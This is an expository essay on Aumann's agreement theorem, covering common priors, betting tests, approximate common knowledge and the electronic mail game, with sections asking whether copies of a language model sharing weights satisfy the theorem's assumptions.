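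Aumann and Hart, in *Agreeing on Decisions*, accept that Moses and Nachum found a flaw and give a version of the theorem that avoids it. According to Tarbush, their version covers only decisions that do not depend on what agents know about each other's knowledge. It would not cover a client whose decision to pay for an analyst's advice depends on knowing that the analyst is better informed. Tarbush instead adds imaginary states in which one agent secretly knows less, so that the union of two cells becomes a possible state of information.

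Samet solved this in 2010 by comparing two agents in the same state. If Bob knows that Alice knows at least as much as he does, and knows her decision, he should make the same decision. By this principle, Maigret should arrest A, because he knows that Columbo is better informed and will do so.

The principle leads to another proof of the theorem. The proof adds a third detective from the same police school, whom Samet calls E. P. Dummy and who knows only what is common knowledge between Alice and Bob. Dummy knows that each of them knows at least as much as Dummy does. If their decisions are common knowledge, Dummy knows those too, and by the principle must make the same decision as each of them. Alice and Bob must therefore have made the same decision. The proof assumes that adding Dummy would not change what Alice and Bob decide, and that Dummy can also follow the principle.

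### What the theorem does not guarantee

The theorem allows agents to disagree before they talk. Aumann gives the example of two people who consider every possible bias of a coin equally likely. Each tosses it once in private. One gets heads and assigns a probability of 2/3 to heads on the next toss, while the other gets tails and assigns 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can infer the other's toss, and both move to 1/2. If each had tossed the coin four times, and one had got three heads and the other a single head, their posteriors would also have been 2/3 and 1/3. A person who did not know how many times the other had tossed the coin could therefore not tell how much evidence the other's number was based on.

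Agents can have common knowledge that they disagree. Suppose a coin has landed and agent 2 has seen it, but agent 1 has not. It is common knowledge that agent 1's probability of heads is 1/2 and agent 2's is either 0 or 1, so it is common knowledge that the two differ. This does not contradict the theorem, because it is not common knowledge which of the two probabilities agent 2 holds. However, Bonanno and Nehring's survey includes a stronger result that rules out common knowledge of the direction of a disagreement. It cannot be common knowledge that agent 1's probability is at least some number and agent 2's is below it. For the same reason, two people with the same prior who care only about their average winnings cannot have common knowledge that both expect to gain from a bet between them.

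Agreement also doesn't mean that the agents have used all their evidence. In an example from *Agreeing to agree* (Lehrer and Samet, 2011), two firms each know only whether they themselves are making a profit or a loss. Suppose the prior probability is 0.4 that both are making a profit, 0.4 that both are making a loss, and 0.1 for each of the two mixed cases. Each firm then assigns a probability of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 to their results being the same, whatever its own result is. This is common knowledge, so the firms agree, and telling each other "0.8" would reveal nothing. But in one case out of five their results differ, and both assign a probability of 0.8 to something false. If they had shared their results, they would have known for certain whether they matched.

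Sharing opinions can also leave agents further from the truth than they were at the start. Bonanno and Nehring describe two scientists who initially assign a probability of 75% to a proposition that is in fact false. Each runs a different experiment, and their probabilities change to about 86% and 71%. They then exchange opinions until they agree on 78%. Neither makes a mistake, but their evidence happens to be misleading, and the theorem doesn't rule this out.

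### Disagreement between people as evidence about priors

The game theorist John Harsanyi had argued that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann points out that this amounts to assuming a common prior, and that his theorem might count as evidence against that assumption, because people who respect each other's opinions do disagree about probabilities. If their opinions are common knowledge, the theorem implies that they cannot all be ideal reasoners with the same prior.

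Aumann did not find this evidence conclusive, because people may respect each other's judgement and still suspect each other of errors in calculating their posteriors. He had in mind systematic biases such as those studied by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Tversky had also suggested to him that people may disregard information that is unpleasant or conflicts with what they already think. Suspecting such a bias in someone is a reason to give that person's opinion less weight.

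Besides a common prior and correct updating, the usual proof assumes common knowledge of which prior the agents share, that each updates on it correctly, that each knows what it knows, and that each updates only on truths. Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* constructs cases in which one of these things is true but not common knowledge. The agents have the same prior and make no mistakes, but they have common knowledge of their different posteriors. An open disagreement may therefore come from what agents believe about each other's reasoning, even if their priors are identical.

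Agreement can also follow without a single prior over all possible states. In *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement*, Yang and Brandenburger (2026) assume instead that two agents would assign the same probabilities whenever they had the same information. They also assume that each agent is certain of its own beliefs and treats whatever it is certain of as part of its information. Under these assumptions, the agents cannot disagree once each is certain of the other's posterior, certain that the other is certain, and so on.

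## The common prior, and whether copies of a model have one

Most criticism of Aumann's theorem has focused on the assumption of a common prior. Two agents could start with different probabilities for the same states, update correctly, tell each other their posteriors, and still disagree. So we can learn little from the theorem about people, or about copies of a model, unless there is some reason for their starting probabilities to match.

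### Harsanyi's doctrine

Economists use the name "Harsanyi doctrine" for the view that people's priors should be the same. Under this doctrine, people's opinions can differ only because they have different information. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, defends it by contrasting probabilities with tastes. He argues that tastes are personal, so it would be silly to ask an expert what one ought to like, but people do ask experts how likely something is, and they criticise each other for wishful thinking. Aumann also interprets "information" so broadly that it includes upbringing and genes. This makes the doctrine hard to test, because almost any difference between two people then counts as a difference in information.

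Another argument for the doctrine is that economic models predict very little without it. Aumann describes a game in which one player wins whatever the other loses. With a common prior, the players make one particular pair of safe moves, and the first player wins 1 from the second. With different priors, both can prefer riskier moves, and each can expect to win 3.

Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists accept personal utilities but not personal probabilities, when the standard theory derives both separately for each decision-maker. A model with freely chosen priors can explain almost anything, but so can a model with freely chosen utilities, as Hédoin (2016) notes in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, and economists use those all the time.

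*A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (Gul, 1998) raises a more basic problem about what a prior is. If it is a belief that someone really held at an earlier time, it has a clear meaning, but nothing in Bayesian theory requires everyone to have held the same one. Alternatively, the model might describe only present beliefs, including what each agent thinks, what each thinks the others think, and so on. The states are then a device for writing these beliefs down, and a probability for each state "before all information" doesn't describe what anyone ever thought.

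Aumann replied that the earlier stage can be hypothetical. According to Hédoin, the reply requires that agents with the same information have the same probabilities and that they update by Bayes' rule. Aumann proved that agents who meet both conditions have a common prior, and argued that axioms often refer to situations that never occur. Hédoin finds this circular, because the first condition is almost the doctrine itself. People who bet against each other on sports often seem to have the same information but different probabilities. The objection seems right to me about people, since Aumann's proof gives no independent reason to think they meet the first condition.

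### The betting test

*How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information* (Bonanno and Nehring, 1996) answers Gul by explaining the common prior in terms of present beliefs alone. It uses Gul's example. Agent 1 knows whether it is raining. Agent 2 does not, and assigns rain a probability of either 0.4 or 0.5. Agent 1 thinks these two values are equally likely. All of this is common knowledge. The last column of the table describes a contract that pays a different amount in each state.

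| State | Raining? | Agent 2's probability of rain | Contract pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.5 | 22 |
| 3 | No | 0.4 | 20 |
| 4 | No | 0.5 | 2 |

No single prior fits these beliefs. To match agent 1's beliefs, a prior must make states 1 and 2 equally likely, and states 3 and 4 equally likely. To match agent 2's, it must make states 2 and 4 equally likely. All four states would then have the same probability, but agent 2's beliefs also require state 3 to be 1.5 times as likely as state 1.

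The agents value the contract differently because of the mismatch. Agent 1 values it at (0 + 22)/2 = 11 if it is raining and at (20 + 2)/2 = 11 if it is not. Agent 2 values it at 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 20 = 12 in states 1 and 3, and at (22 + 2)/2 = 12 in states 2 and 4. If agent 1 sells the contract to agent 2 for 11.50, each expects to gain 0.50, and this is common knowledge.

More generally, when the number of states is finite, a common prior exists exactly when there is no such bet. A bet is any set of payments between the agents that adds up to zero in every state. Hellman's *Almost Common Priors* credits the result to Morris, Feinberg and Samet, among others.

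One half of the proof is a short argument by contradiction. Suppose the agents have a common prior and each expects to gain in every one of its cells. Each agent's expected gain under the prior is an average of its expected gains in those cells, so it is positive, and the total across agents is positive too. But the total must be zero, because the payments add up to zero.

For the other half, take two agents and collect, for each, all the priors that would produce its present beliefs. Any mixture of two priors in a collection is also in that collection, so if the two collections have no prior in common, a flat boundary separates them. The coefficients of that boundary give the payments for a bet that both agents want to make. The test can fail when there are infinitely many states. *Bayesian Games with a Continuum of States* gives cases in which agents would refuse a trade before receiving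 their information but all accept it afterwards.

Agents with the same goals have no reason to win money from each other, but an outsider can still exploit them if they fail the test. Suppose the two agents share one purse. A dealer buys the contract from agent 1 for 11.10 and sells it to agent 2 for 11.90. Each agent expects its own trade to add to the purse, but the contract payments cancel out and the purse is certain to lose 0.80.

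Agents can pass the test even if they started with different priors. In an example of Hellman's with eight states, agent 1's prior gives 1/9 to each of the first six states and 1/6 to each of the last two. Agent 2's gives 1/16 to each of the first four and 3/16 to each of the last four. Agent 1 then learns which of the cells {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8} contains the true state, and agent 2 learns whether it is in {1, 2, 3, 4} or {5, 6, 7, 8}. Each agent then considers the states in that cell equally likely, just as if both had started with 1/8 for every state. Each agent's prior differed from that uniform prior only in the probabilities of the agent's own cells, and the agent now knows which of those cells contains the true state.

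### Nearly common priors

Hellman also measures how far agents are from having a common prior. For two agents, the prior distance δ is the smallest gap between a prior that fits one agent's present beliefs and a prior that fits the other's. The gap between two priors is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event.

In the rain example, the closest priors are (5/22, 5/22, 6/22, 6/22) for agent 1 and (4/22, 6/22, 6/22, 6/22) for agent 2, so δ is 1/22. Hellman proves that if two agents' posteriors for an event are common knowledge, they differ by at most δ. The same limit applies to the values they assign to any contract that pays between 0 and 1, if those values are common knowledge. The rain contract pays between 0 and 22, so its limit is 22δ, or 1, which is the gap between 11 and 12.

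Aumann's theorem is the case where δ is 0, so it doesn't fail abruptly when priors differ slightly. If δ were one in a billion, a bet would need more than 50 million dollars at stake for two people to openly expect to gain more than five cents each.

Small differences in priors can still become large disagreements after a rare event. Suppose two agents both give a server failure a probability of 1% and disagree only about what would cause it. Their priors can differ by at most 0.01. But if the server fails and this becomes common knowledge, they may disagree completely about the cause. Hellman's limit does not rule this out, because it assumes that no common knowledge has narrowed down the possible states.

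### Tracing priors to their origins

If two people have different priors, something must have caused the difference. Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* suggests going back to before that cause took effect. If different teachers made the difference, the two people had the same prior before they met their teachers, and what looked like different priors were posteriors formed after different experiences. Cowen and Hanson take this reasoning back to conception, when genes are the only possible cause left. But someone who knows that other genes would have led them to the opposite opinion has little reason to trust the one they have.

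*Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (Hanson, 2006) turns this into a formal argument. An ordinary model can't describe uncertainty about where priors come from, because it treats every agent's prior as common knowledge. Hanson adds an imaginary earlier stage at which the agent does not yet know which priors anyone will receive.

1. Each state now also specifies which prior each agent receives. Call these p₁ and p₂.
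2. Agent 1 has a pre-prior, q₁, which assigns probabilities to these larger states. It contains agent 1's beliefs about how priors come about, for example through genes. Agent 2's pre-prior may be different.
3. Agent 1's prior should be what its pre-prior becomes on learning which priors the agents received. For every ordinary event E, q₁(E | p₁, p₂) = p₁(E). Hanson calls this condition pre-rationality.
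4. The right-hand side does not contain p₂. Once agent 1 takes its own prior into account, the other agent's prior must therefore carry no further information about E.
5. Suppose agent 1 received prior P and agent 2 received P′, and that agent 1 thinks E would have been just as likely if they had received each other's priors. The condition gives P(E) in the actual case and P′(E) in the exchanged case, so P(E) = P′(E).

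Hanson's example is two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. If they attribute this to different priors, each must believe that the size of the universe influenced their own prior but not the other's. Genetics doesn't support this belief, because siblings inherit their genes at random, and whether optimism is justified doesn't affect who gets a gene for it. Agents who agree enough about where their priors came from must therefore have the same prior.

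Wei Dai's main counterexample is a robot whose programmer tosses a coin to choose its prior. Demski (2018), in *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, describes a version in which the robot will believe that coins land heads either two thirds or one third of the time. Pre-rationality requires the robot's pre-prior to give heads a higher probability if the robot received the two-thirds prior. But the robot knows that the programmer's toss has no effect on later coins, so it can't satisfy this condition, even though it breaks no law of probability.

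Demski reads Wei Dai as objecting that pre-rationality requires agents to believe that a rational process created them. Hanson denied this and said that it only requires agents to take account of how they were made. Demski agrees with Hanson that something is wrong with the robot's confidence, but thinks that pre-rationality gives the robot no way to correct it. Hanson answered that theories of rationality advance by adding one constraint at a time, and that a procedure for becoming fully rational is too much to ask.

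Wei Dai's *Reflections on Prerationality* proposes a partial remedy. The robot could reason that the version of itself with the other prior is in a symmetrical position, so if one moved to a probability of 1/2 for heads, the only number with this symmetry, the other would too. In a related example from Demski, cosmic rays occasionally alter a robot's stored beliefs, and its designer could build it to repair them when it finds evidence of the damage. But Demski doubts that a condition about pre-priors can bind real agents, because no real agent has a pre-prior.

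Wei Dai also objects that the same reasoning would apply to utilities. Genes influence what people want as well as what they believe, so pre-rational agents would all have to want the same things, which seems absurd. Hanson replied that values are about the agent, while beliefs are about the world and so should not change when only the believer changes. Hanson's later post *Rationality Requires Common Priors* adds that calling an event unlikely is different from saying that it matters little. Dai's objection does not apply to agents who already have the same goals. A more serious problem for them is that they may learn that their priors differ by accident without learning which prior to adopt.

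### Whether evidence removes the difference

Agents with different priors could perhaps just wait for more evidence. Aumann recalls that Savage used to point out that all reasonable priors lead to similar conclusions after enough observations. Suppose one agent gives repair X a prior probability of 0.5 and another gives it 0.01. Both read the same ten log entries, each 80% reliable. Eight point to X and two to repair Y. Each entry for X multiplies the odds of X by 4 and each entry for Y divides them by 4, so the ten entries multiply them by 4⁶ = 4,096. The agents' posteriors are then 0.9998 and 0.98, but an agent with a prior of exactly 0 would stay at 0.

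In 1962, Blackwell and Dubins showed that two agents with different priors can each be certain that their forecasts of future evidence will become arbitrarily close if two conditions hold. Both must see the same growing stream of evidence, and neither may assign zero probability to anything the other considers possible. The second condition is stricter than it looks because it also covers infinite sequences. Suppose one agent is certain that a coin lands heads 50% of the time and another is certain that it does so 60% of the time. Both consider every finite series of tosses possible, but each rules out the long-run share of heads that the other expects, so their forecasts stay at 50% and 60% however many tosses they see.

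Agents who come to make the same forecasts may still disagree about what explains the evidence. Suppose two agents both give repair X a prior probability of 0.5, and both know that 80% of log entries point to the right file unless someone has swapped the files' labels, in which case 80% point to the wrong one. Agent A gives a swap a probability of 0.1, and B gives it 0.6. They read thousands of entries, and 80% point to X. Both now expect 80% of future entries to point to X. But A gives repair X a probability of 0.9 and B gives it 0.4, and further entries will not change either probability.

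Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz proved in 2016 that even a vanishingly small amount of uncertainty about how signals relate to the truth can leave agents with substantially different beliefs after infinitely many signals. Agents who don't agree about what log entries mean may therefore still hold different beliefs, however many entries they read.

### What to do with one goal and several priors

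Suppose the members of a team have the same utility function u but different priors p₁, …, pₙ, and cannot persuade each other. They have to choose a policy π, which specifies what each member will do after anything that member might learn. By member i's prior, its expected utility is

EUᵢ(π) = Σ_ω pᵢ(ω) u(π, ω)

where Σ_ω means the sum over all states ω. The team should reject a policy if every member expects more from some other policy. If the team may also choose between policies at random, any policy that survives this test maximises a weighted sum w₁EU₁ + … + wₙEUₙ, for some weights that are not negative and add up to 1. Because u is the same for everyone, the weighted sum can be rearranged:

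Σᵢ wᵢ Σ_ω pᵢ(ω) u(π, ω) = Σ_ω [Σᵢ wᵢ pᵢ(ω)] u(π, ω)

The expression in square brackets is the weighted average of the priors. The team should therefore act like a single agent whose prior is that average.

When evidence D arrives, the team updates the average by Bayes' rule. This is the same as updating each member's beliefs separately and replacing each weight wᵢ with

wᵢpᵢ(D) / [w₁p₁(D) + … + wₙpₙ(D)]

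Weight moves towards the members who thought the evidence more likely before it arrived. The table shows this for two members with equal weights who see a signal for repair X that is 80% reliable.

| | Prior for X | Probability given to the signal | New weight | Posterior for X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Team | 0.55 | 0.53 | 1 | 0.83 |

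Averaging the two posteriors with equal weights would have given 0.79. Suppose repair X is worth making only if its probability is above 0.8. The team's best plan is then to make the repair if this signal arrives, but if the team went back to equal weights after seeing the signal, it would not make the repair.

In 2017 Critch and Russell proved a related result for people who differ in their utilities as well as their priors. If a machine serves all of them efficiently, as judged by each person's own beliefs and utilities, it must gradually give more priority to the wishes of those whose beliefs best predict events. If they all share one goal, only the influence of each person's beliefs on the machine changes.

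The derivation does not determine the initial weights. Equal weights seem natural when the priors differ by accident, since nobody can explain why one deserves more trust. The derivation also applies only to priors. If A and B both start at 0.5 and each sees a separate signal that raises their probability for X to 0.8, the average of their posteriors is 0.8, but the two signals together support a probability of 0.94.

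### Copies of a model

Two instances with the same weights compute the same probabilities for the next piece of text when their contexts are identical, apart from small rounding differences in the hardware. This is the closest real agents come to having a common prior. Aumann's condition that agents with the same information have the same probabilities is questionable for people, but it follows from how the copies work.

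Gul's objection is also weaker for copies of a model. Developers can start a fresh instance with an almost empty context and ask it how likely something is. Its answer reflects everything the model learned in training but comes before any information that differs between the copies, which is all the theorem requires. The copies also cannot dispute their origins, because the same training produced both and exchanging their weights would change nothing.

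To have a common prior, copies of a model must update coherently as well as give identical responses. Suppose a fresh instance gives repair X a probability of 0.5 and gives equal probabilities to the next log entry pointing to X or Y. After an entry for X, the model gives repair X a probability of 0.9, and after an entry for Y, 0.3. These average 0.6 instead of the original 0.5, so no single prior fits all the numbers.

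Suppose copy B has read the entry and copy A has not. A sells B a contract that pays 1 if X is the right repair. The price is 0.85 if the entry points to X and 0.25 if it points to Y. B expects to gain 0.05 in either case. A expects to receive 0.55 for a contract it values at 0.5, so it also expects to gain 0.05. The copies fail the betting test even though they have the same weights. The only way to find out how large such gaps are in practice is to measure how models update.

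Different opening instructions can also lead copies to different beliefs. If one copy's instructions mention that the log server is unreliable, that is evidence, and the other copy could learn it too. An instruction to play a pessimistic reviewer may lower a copy's probabilities without giving it any evidence. *Hansonian Pre-Rationality* describes a similar case, a hypothetical AI whose drunk programmer set its level of optimism by hitting keys at random. Hanson's argument implies that a copy should not trust pessimism it knows came from an assigned role. Other copies can correct for the role if they know about it, but otherwise they may mistake the pessimism for evidence that something is wrong.

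Developers also fine-tune models, which means training them further, usually on a narrower set of examples. This changes the weights, so a variant fine-tuned on medical texts and one fine-tuned on legal texts may respond differently to the same context. One could treat the original weights as the common prior and the extra training as evidence, much as Aumann treats upbringing. But the variants cannot share their training examples with each other as they could share a document. If they were trained on the same examples in different random orders, their differences would resemble those between siblings, and neither would have grounds to prefer its own view. A developer could then count their views equally at first and rely more on whichever variant predicts better.

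Even exact copies of a language model may give different probabilities if they have read the same facts in different words or in a different order. In Aumann's model, an event is a set of states, and its probability doesn't depend on how it is described. But a language model responds to text, so it might give a probability of 0.7 to "repair X will work" and 0.4 to "repair X will fail", which add up to more than 1. The same weights guarantee the same probabilities only if the copies' contexts match word for word, and the contexts stop matching as soon as the copies open different files.

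## Common knowledge, and what happens when it is only approximate

Even if two copies of a model have a common prior, Aumann's theorem applies to them only if their posteriors are common knowledge. This means that each knows the other's posterior, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. No finite agent could check these conditions one at a time, but people easily get common knowledge by witnessing something together. If a glass falls off the table between two people, both see it fall, and each sees that the other saw it.

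Lederman calls an event public if every agent knows of it whenever it happens. A public event meets all the conditions for common knowledge at once. The glass could not have fallen without both people knowing it, so anyone who knows that it fell also knows that the other knows, and can repeat this inference indefinitely. Copies of a model can come close to common knowledge of a fact if their opening instructions include the fact and a statement that every copy receives the same instructions.

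Messages are less useful for creating common knowledge. In a standard example, two generals camp on hills on either side of an enemy. They will win if both attack and suffer a disaster if only one does. They can communicate only by sending messengers through the enemy camp. The first general sends word of an attack at dawn but doesn't know whether the messenger got through. The second sends a confirmation but doesn't know whether that got through.

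Halpern and Moses proved that no number of messages can create common knowledge over a channel that may lose any of them. Each message that arrives adds at most one more level of "A knows that B knows", and the sender of the last message cannot know that it arrived.

Delays can have the same effect even if every message arrives. Suppose a message has no timestamp and takes either no time or one second to arrive. The sender must wait a second to be sure that it has arrived. For all the receiver knows, the message arrived instantly, so the receiver must wait a second after getting it to be sure that the sender is sure. Every further round takes one more second. A shared clock solves the problem, because the arrival of a message timestamped noon is common knowledge one second after noon.

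### The electronic mail game

Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, sets out an argument that the generals should never attack. Suppose it is common knowledge that each attacks only if he believes the other will. If they attack, each believes that both will, each believes that the other believes this, and so on. So they attack only if they have a common belief that both will, which their messages cannot create. The conclusion seems absurd, since a general would find it hard to justify staying in camp after seventeen messages.

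*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) turned the problem into a game with exact probabilities and payoffs. In Lederman's version, two players called Row and Column each choose a safe action or a risky one. A fair coin determines whether conditions are good or bad. In bad conditions, the risky action has a payoff of −2 for whoever takes it, and the safe action has a payoff of 0. The table shows the payoffs in good conditions, with Row's first.

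| Good conditions | Column plays safe | Column takes the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays safe | 0, 0 | 0, −2 |
| Row takes the risk | −2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Only Row learns what the conditions are. If they are good, Row's computer sends a message to Column's. Each computer automatically confirms every message it receives, including confirmations, so the exchange continues until a message gets lost. Each message has a 10% chance of getting lost. Each player then sees how many messages their own computer has sent and chooses an action.

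1. If Row's computer has sent nothing, conditions are bad, so Row plays safe.
2. If Column's computer has sent nothing, either conditions are bad (probability 0.5) or the first message got lost (0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05). Column gives bad conditions a probability of 0.5/0.55 = 10/11. Even if Row would take the risk in the other case, the risky action is worth only −2 × 10/11 + 1 × 1/11, or about −1.7. Column plays safe.
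3. If Row's computer has sent one message and received no answer, either that message got lost (0.05) or the confirmation did (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.045). The first has a probability of 0.05/0.095 = 10/19, and Column would then play safe, by step 2. The risky action is worth at most −2 × 10/19 + 1 × 9/19, or about −0.6. Row plays safe.
4. If Column's computer has sent one message, either that message or Row's answer to it got lost. The probabilities are the same as in step 3, and Row would play safe in the first case. Column plays safe.

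The same reasoning applies to every higher number. Players who have exchanged fifty confirmations play safe, just as if they had exchanged none, even though both know that conditions are good and that they could earn 1 each. A more reliable channel doesn't change this, because a player's last message is always slightly more likely to have got lost than the answer to it, so the probability in step 3 never falls below one half.

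Lederman cites several experiments with close relatives of this game, in which people often coordinated by taking the risk after only a few messages. Lederman argues that the theory predicts otherwise because it assumes that the players have common knowledge of each other's rationality. Suppose Column thinks there is a 60% chance that Row is rash and will take the risk after sending one message, while a more careful Row would wait until the second. After sending one message, Column gives a probability of 15/19 to Row taking the risk. The risky action then has an expected payoff of 15/19 − 2 × 4/19 = 7/19, so even a Column who is not rash should take it. A careful Row who expects Column to reason this way can also take the risk, and so on.

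The result also depends on the automatic confirmations. If the computers sent only the first message, Row could take the risk whenever conditions were good, and Column could do so whenever the message arrived. Row would expect 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7, Column would be sure of getting 1 after receiving the message, and neither could do better by changing strategy. With confirmations, this plan fails because a Row who gets no answer has reason to think the message never arrived. According to *Faulty Communication*, Rubinstein's conclusion still holds with more realistic timing, and with more than two players if they meet in groups but never all together.

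### Common p-belief

In 1989, Monderer and Samet proposed a way to measure how close agents are to common knowledge. An agent p-believes a fact if it gives the fact a probability of at least p. A fact is common p-belief if everyone p-believes it, everyone p-believes that everyone p-believes it, and so on.

A single event can again meet all the conditions at once. *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (Pacuit and Yang, 2025) defines a fact as common p-belief if some event has happened such that, whenever it happens, everyone p-believes that it has happened and also p-believes the fact.

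Monderer and Samet proved that if agents have a common prior and their posteriors for an event are common p-belief, those posteriors differ by at most 2(1 − p). Neeman (1996) lowered this limit to 1 − p in *Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs*. If p is 0.95, the limit falls from 0.10 to 0.05. If p is 1, it is 0, as in Aumann's theorem.

Neeman also gives an example that reaches the limit. With p at 0.95, it amounts to a draw from 21 numbered tickets. Agent 1 learns only whether the ticket is number 21, and agent 2 learns only whether it is number 1. Both assess the probability that the ticket is not number 21. If the ticket is between 2 and 20, agent 1 has ruled out number 21, so its posterior is 1. Agent 2 has ruled out only number 1, so its posterior is 19/20, or 0.95. Each agent also assigns a probability of exactly 0.95 to the ticket being between 2 and 20.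 The posteriors are therefore common 0.95-belief, and they differ by 0.05.

The proof is a looser version of Aumann's averaging argument. Each agent's posterior is an average over a set made up of its own cells. When the posteriors are common p-belief, the two agents' sets overlap, and the overlap has at least a share p of each set's probability. Let x be the probability of the event within the overlap. An agent's posterior is lowest if the event never happens in the rest of its set and highest if it always does, so the posterior must lie between px and px + (1 − p). Both posteriors lie in this range, so they differ by at most 1 − p.

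Pawlowitsch and colleagues prove a limit on how far posteriors can differ that also covers continuous quantities, and they apply their methods to noisy communication. Suppose each agent can recognise a certain situation with an error of at most a share δ of its probability, and the posteriors have their stated values in all but a share ε of that situation. The posteriors then differ by at most 2(δ + ε). If δ is 0.01 and ε is 0.02, the limit is 0.06. Pacuit and Yang extend Neeman's result to agents whose beliefs take forms other than probabilities, such as rankings of how surprising each possibility would be.

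### Why beliefs stay close when coordination fails

The players in the mail game rarely disagree much about the conditions. Row always knows them. After receiving one message, Column is certain that they are good, and otherwise gives good conditions a probability of 1/11. Their probabilities therefore differ by more than 0.1 only if the first message gets lost, which happens 5% of the time. The players fail to coordinate because each is unsure what the other will do.

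Morris (1999), in *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, explains how the two problems differ. Approximate agreement requires only what Morris calls weak common p-belief, meaning that a fact would be common p-belief if the agents ignored some of their information. Suppose the first message has arrived and both players ignore the confirmations. Row assigns probability 0.9 to the message having arrived, and Column is certain that Row knows the conditions, so good conditions are common 0.9-belief. If the players take the confirmations into account, each assigns probability of only 9/19, or about 0.47, to their own last message having arrived, so good conditions are never common p-belief for p above 9/19.

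The agreement theorem still holds when information is ignored, because its proof uses averages. If Column's posterior is the same after one message as after fifty, it is also the same for someone who has lost count of the messages. But a player who has to act cannot ignore an unanswered message, because it changes how likely the other player is to take the risk.

How much common belief agents need to coordinate depends on their payoffs. In the mail game, taking the risk is worthwhile only if the other player does so with probability at least 2/3, which is well above 9/19. But Row and Column do not have the same goal, since in good conditions a player who plays safe loses nothing when the other takes the risk alone.

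Now suppose that both lose 2 whenever one of them takes the risk alone, or either takes it in bad conditions. Let q be the probability that the other player takes the risk in good conditions. Taking the risk is worth q − 2(1 − q), and playing safe is worth −2q, because it leaves the other player exposed. Taking the risk is better if q is above 0.4, which 9/19 is. Row can therefore take the risk whenever conditions are good, and Column whenever at least one message has arrived. Neither gains by changing only their own rule. Together, these rules have an expected value of 0.5 × (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2) = 0.35, compared with 0 if both always play safe.

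The same is true for larger losses if the channel is reliable enough. When both players share the loss, the required probability is always below one half, and the probability that is 9/19 in this example rises towards one half as lost messages become rarer. But always playing safe is also person-by-person optimal, so agents with the same goal can still get stuck playing safe.

Agents with close beliefs can still make different choices. Suppose a repair is worth making only if its probability of being right is above 0.8. Two agents with posteriors of 0.82 and 0.78 are within Neeman's limit for common 0.95-belief, but only the first would make the repair.

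### Lederman's four assumptions

All these limits assume that the agents have a correct understanding of how the others reason. As Lederman showed in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, Aumann's proof needs four things to be common knowledge as well as true:

1. which prior the agents share;
2. that each agent updates by Bayes' rule, also called conditionalisation;
3. that an agent who knows something also knows that it knows it;
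4. that agents update only on truths.

Lederman's smallest example concerns the fourth and has two agents, Yes and Maybe. Suppose a server is either repaired or still broken, and both agents give each possibility a prior probability of 0.5. Yes sees a status page that shows the server as repaired, takes this as proof, and becomes certain. The page is right, but it would have shown the same thing if the server were still broken, and Yes would still have believed it. Maybe knows that the page and Yes's reaction would be the same either way and has no other evidence, so Maybe stays at 0.5.

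Yes's posterior is 1 and Maybe's is 0.5 whether or not the server is working, so each is certain of the other's posterior, and both posteriors are common belief. They have the same prior and everything they believe is true, but they still disagree because Maybe cannot rule out that Yes has updated on a falsehood. Aumann's proof fails at its second step because none of Yes's cells contains the state in which the server is broken, so that state is left out of the average.

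The disagreement is only as large as the probability Maybe assigns to a broken server. If the prior probability of a broken server had been 0.05, the posteriors would have been 1 and 0.95.

Lederman's example for the first assumption works like the roll of a die. Two agents, Evens and Odds, assess the probability that the roll is even. Evens learns which of {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6} contains the roll, so Evens's posterior is always 1/2. Odds learns whether the roll is in {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5, 6}. The roll is 1, and both agents' priors make all six numbers equally likely, so Odds's posterior is 1/3. If Odds's prior were the same whatever the roll, a high roll would lead to a posterior of 2/3, and Odds's posterior would not be common knowledge. But in this example, if the roll had been high, Odds would have had a prior that made 5 four times as likely as any other number, which also leads to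 1/3. The posteriors of 1/2 and 1/3 are therefore common knowledge, even though the agents have the same prior.

Agents can still disagree when it is common knowledge that they share a prior, if it is not common knowledge which prior they share. Lederman constructs a case in which two such agents openly hold posteriors of 2/3 and 1/2.

The example for the second assumption is similar. Both agents update correctly, but one would have miscalculated in some states that did not occur, and they openly hold posteriors of 1/3 and 1/2. For the third assumption, Lederman describes an observer who sees a rectangle from far away and cannot distinguish sizes less than 0.6 centimetres apart. The set of sizes she considers possible shifts gradually with the true size, so the sets for different true sizes can overlap instead of forming separate cells. She may therefore know something without knowing that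 she knows it. She openly holds a posterior of 1/2, while someone who has seen nothing holds 5/8. They can disagree this way even when she does know what she knows, if the other person cannot be sure that she does.

The theorem does not require agents to know what they don't know. *Contra Common Knowledge*, an online essay, cites a proof by Samet that drops this assumption but keeps the third and fourth. So the theorem can still apply when an instance is unaware of a file it has not read; that unawareness does not by itself rule it out.

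### What one copy can know about another

A developer can tell an instance that another instance has the same weights, as happens in some experiments. The instance can then be sure that both would respond alike to identical text, but it cannot list the responses those weights would give to every possible text. Two copies may therefore have common knowledge that they share a prior without knowing which prior it is. This violates Lederman's first assumption, even if the copies trust each other completely. If copy B sends copy A its whole context, A can find out how the weights respond to that text, but not how they respond to others.

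Copies also do not know what the others have read. The theorem allows for private evidence, so this breaks none of the four assumptions as long as the text only supplies true evidence. But text can affect a model in other ways. An assigned role, such as pessimistic reviewer, may make B act as if it had a different prior, which breaks the first assumption. B may overlook or misweigh part of a long, confusing context, which breaks the second. B may also use a fact from its context when writing code but fail to mention it when asked what it knows, which breaks the third.

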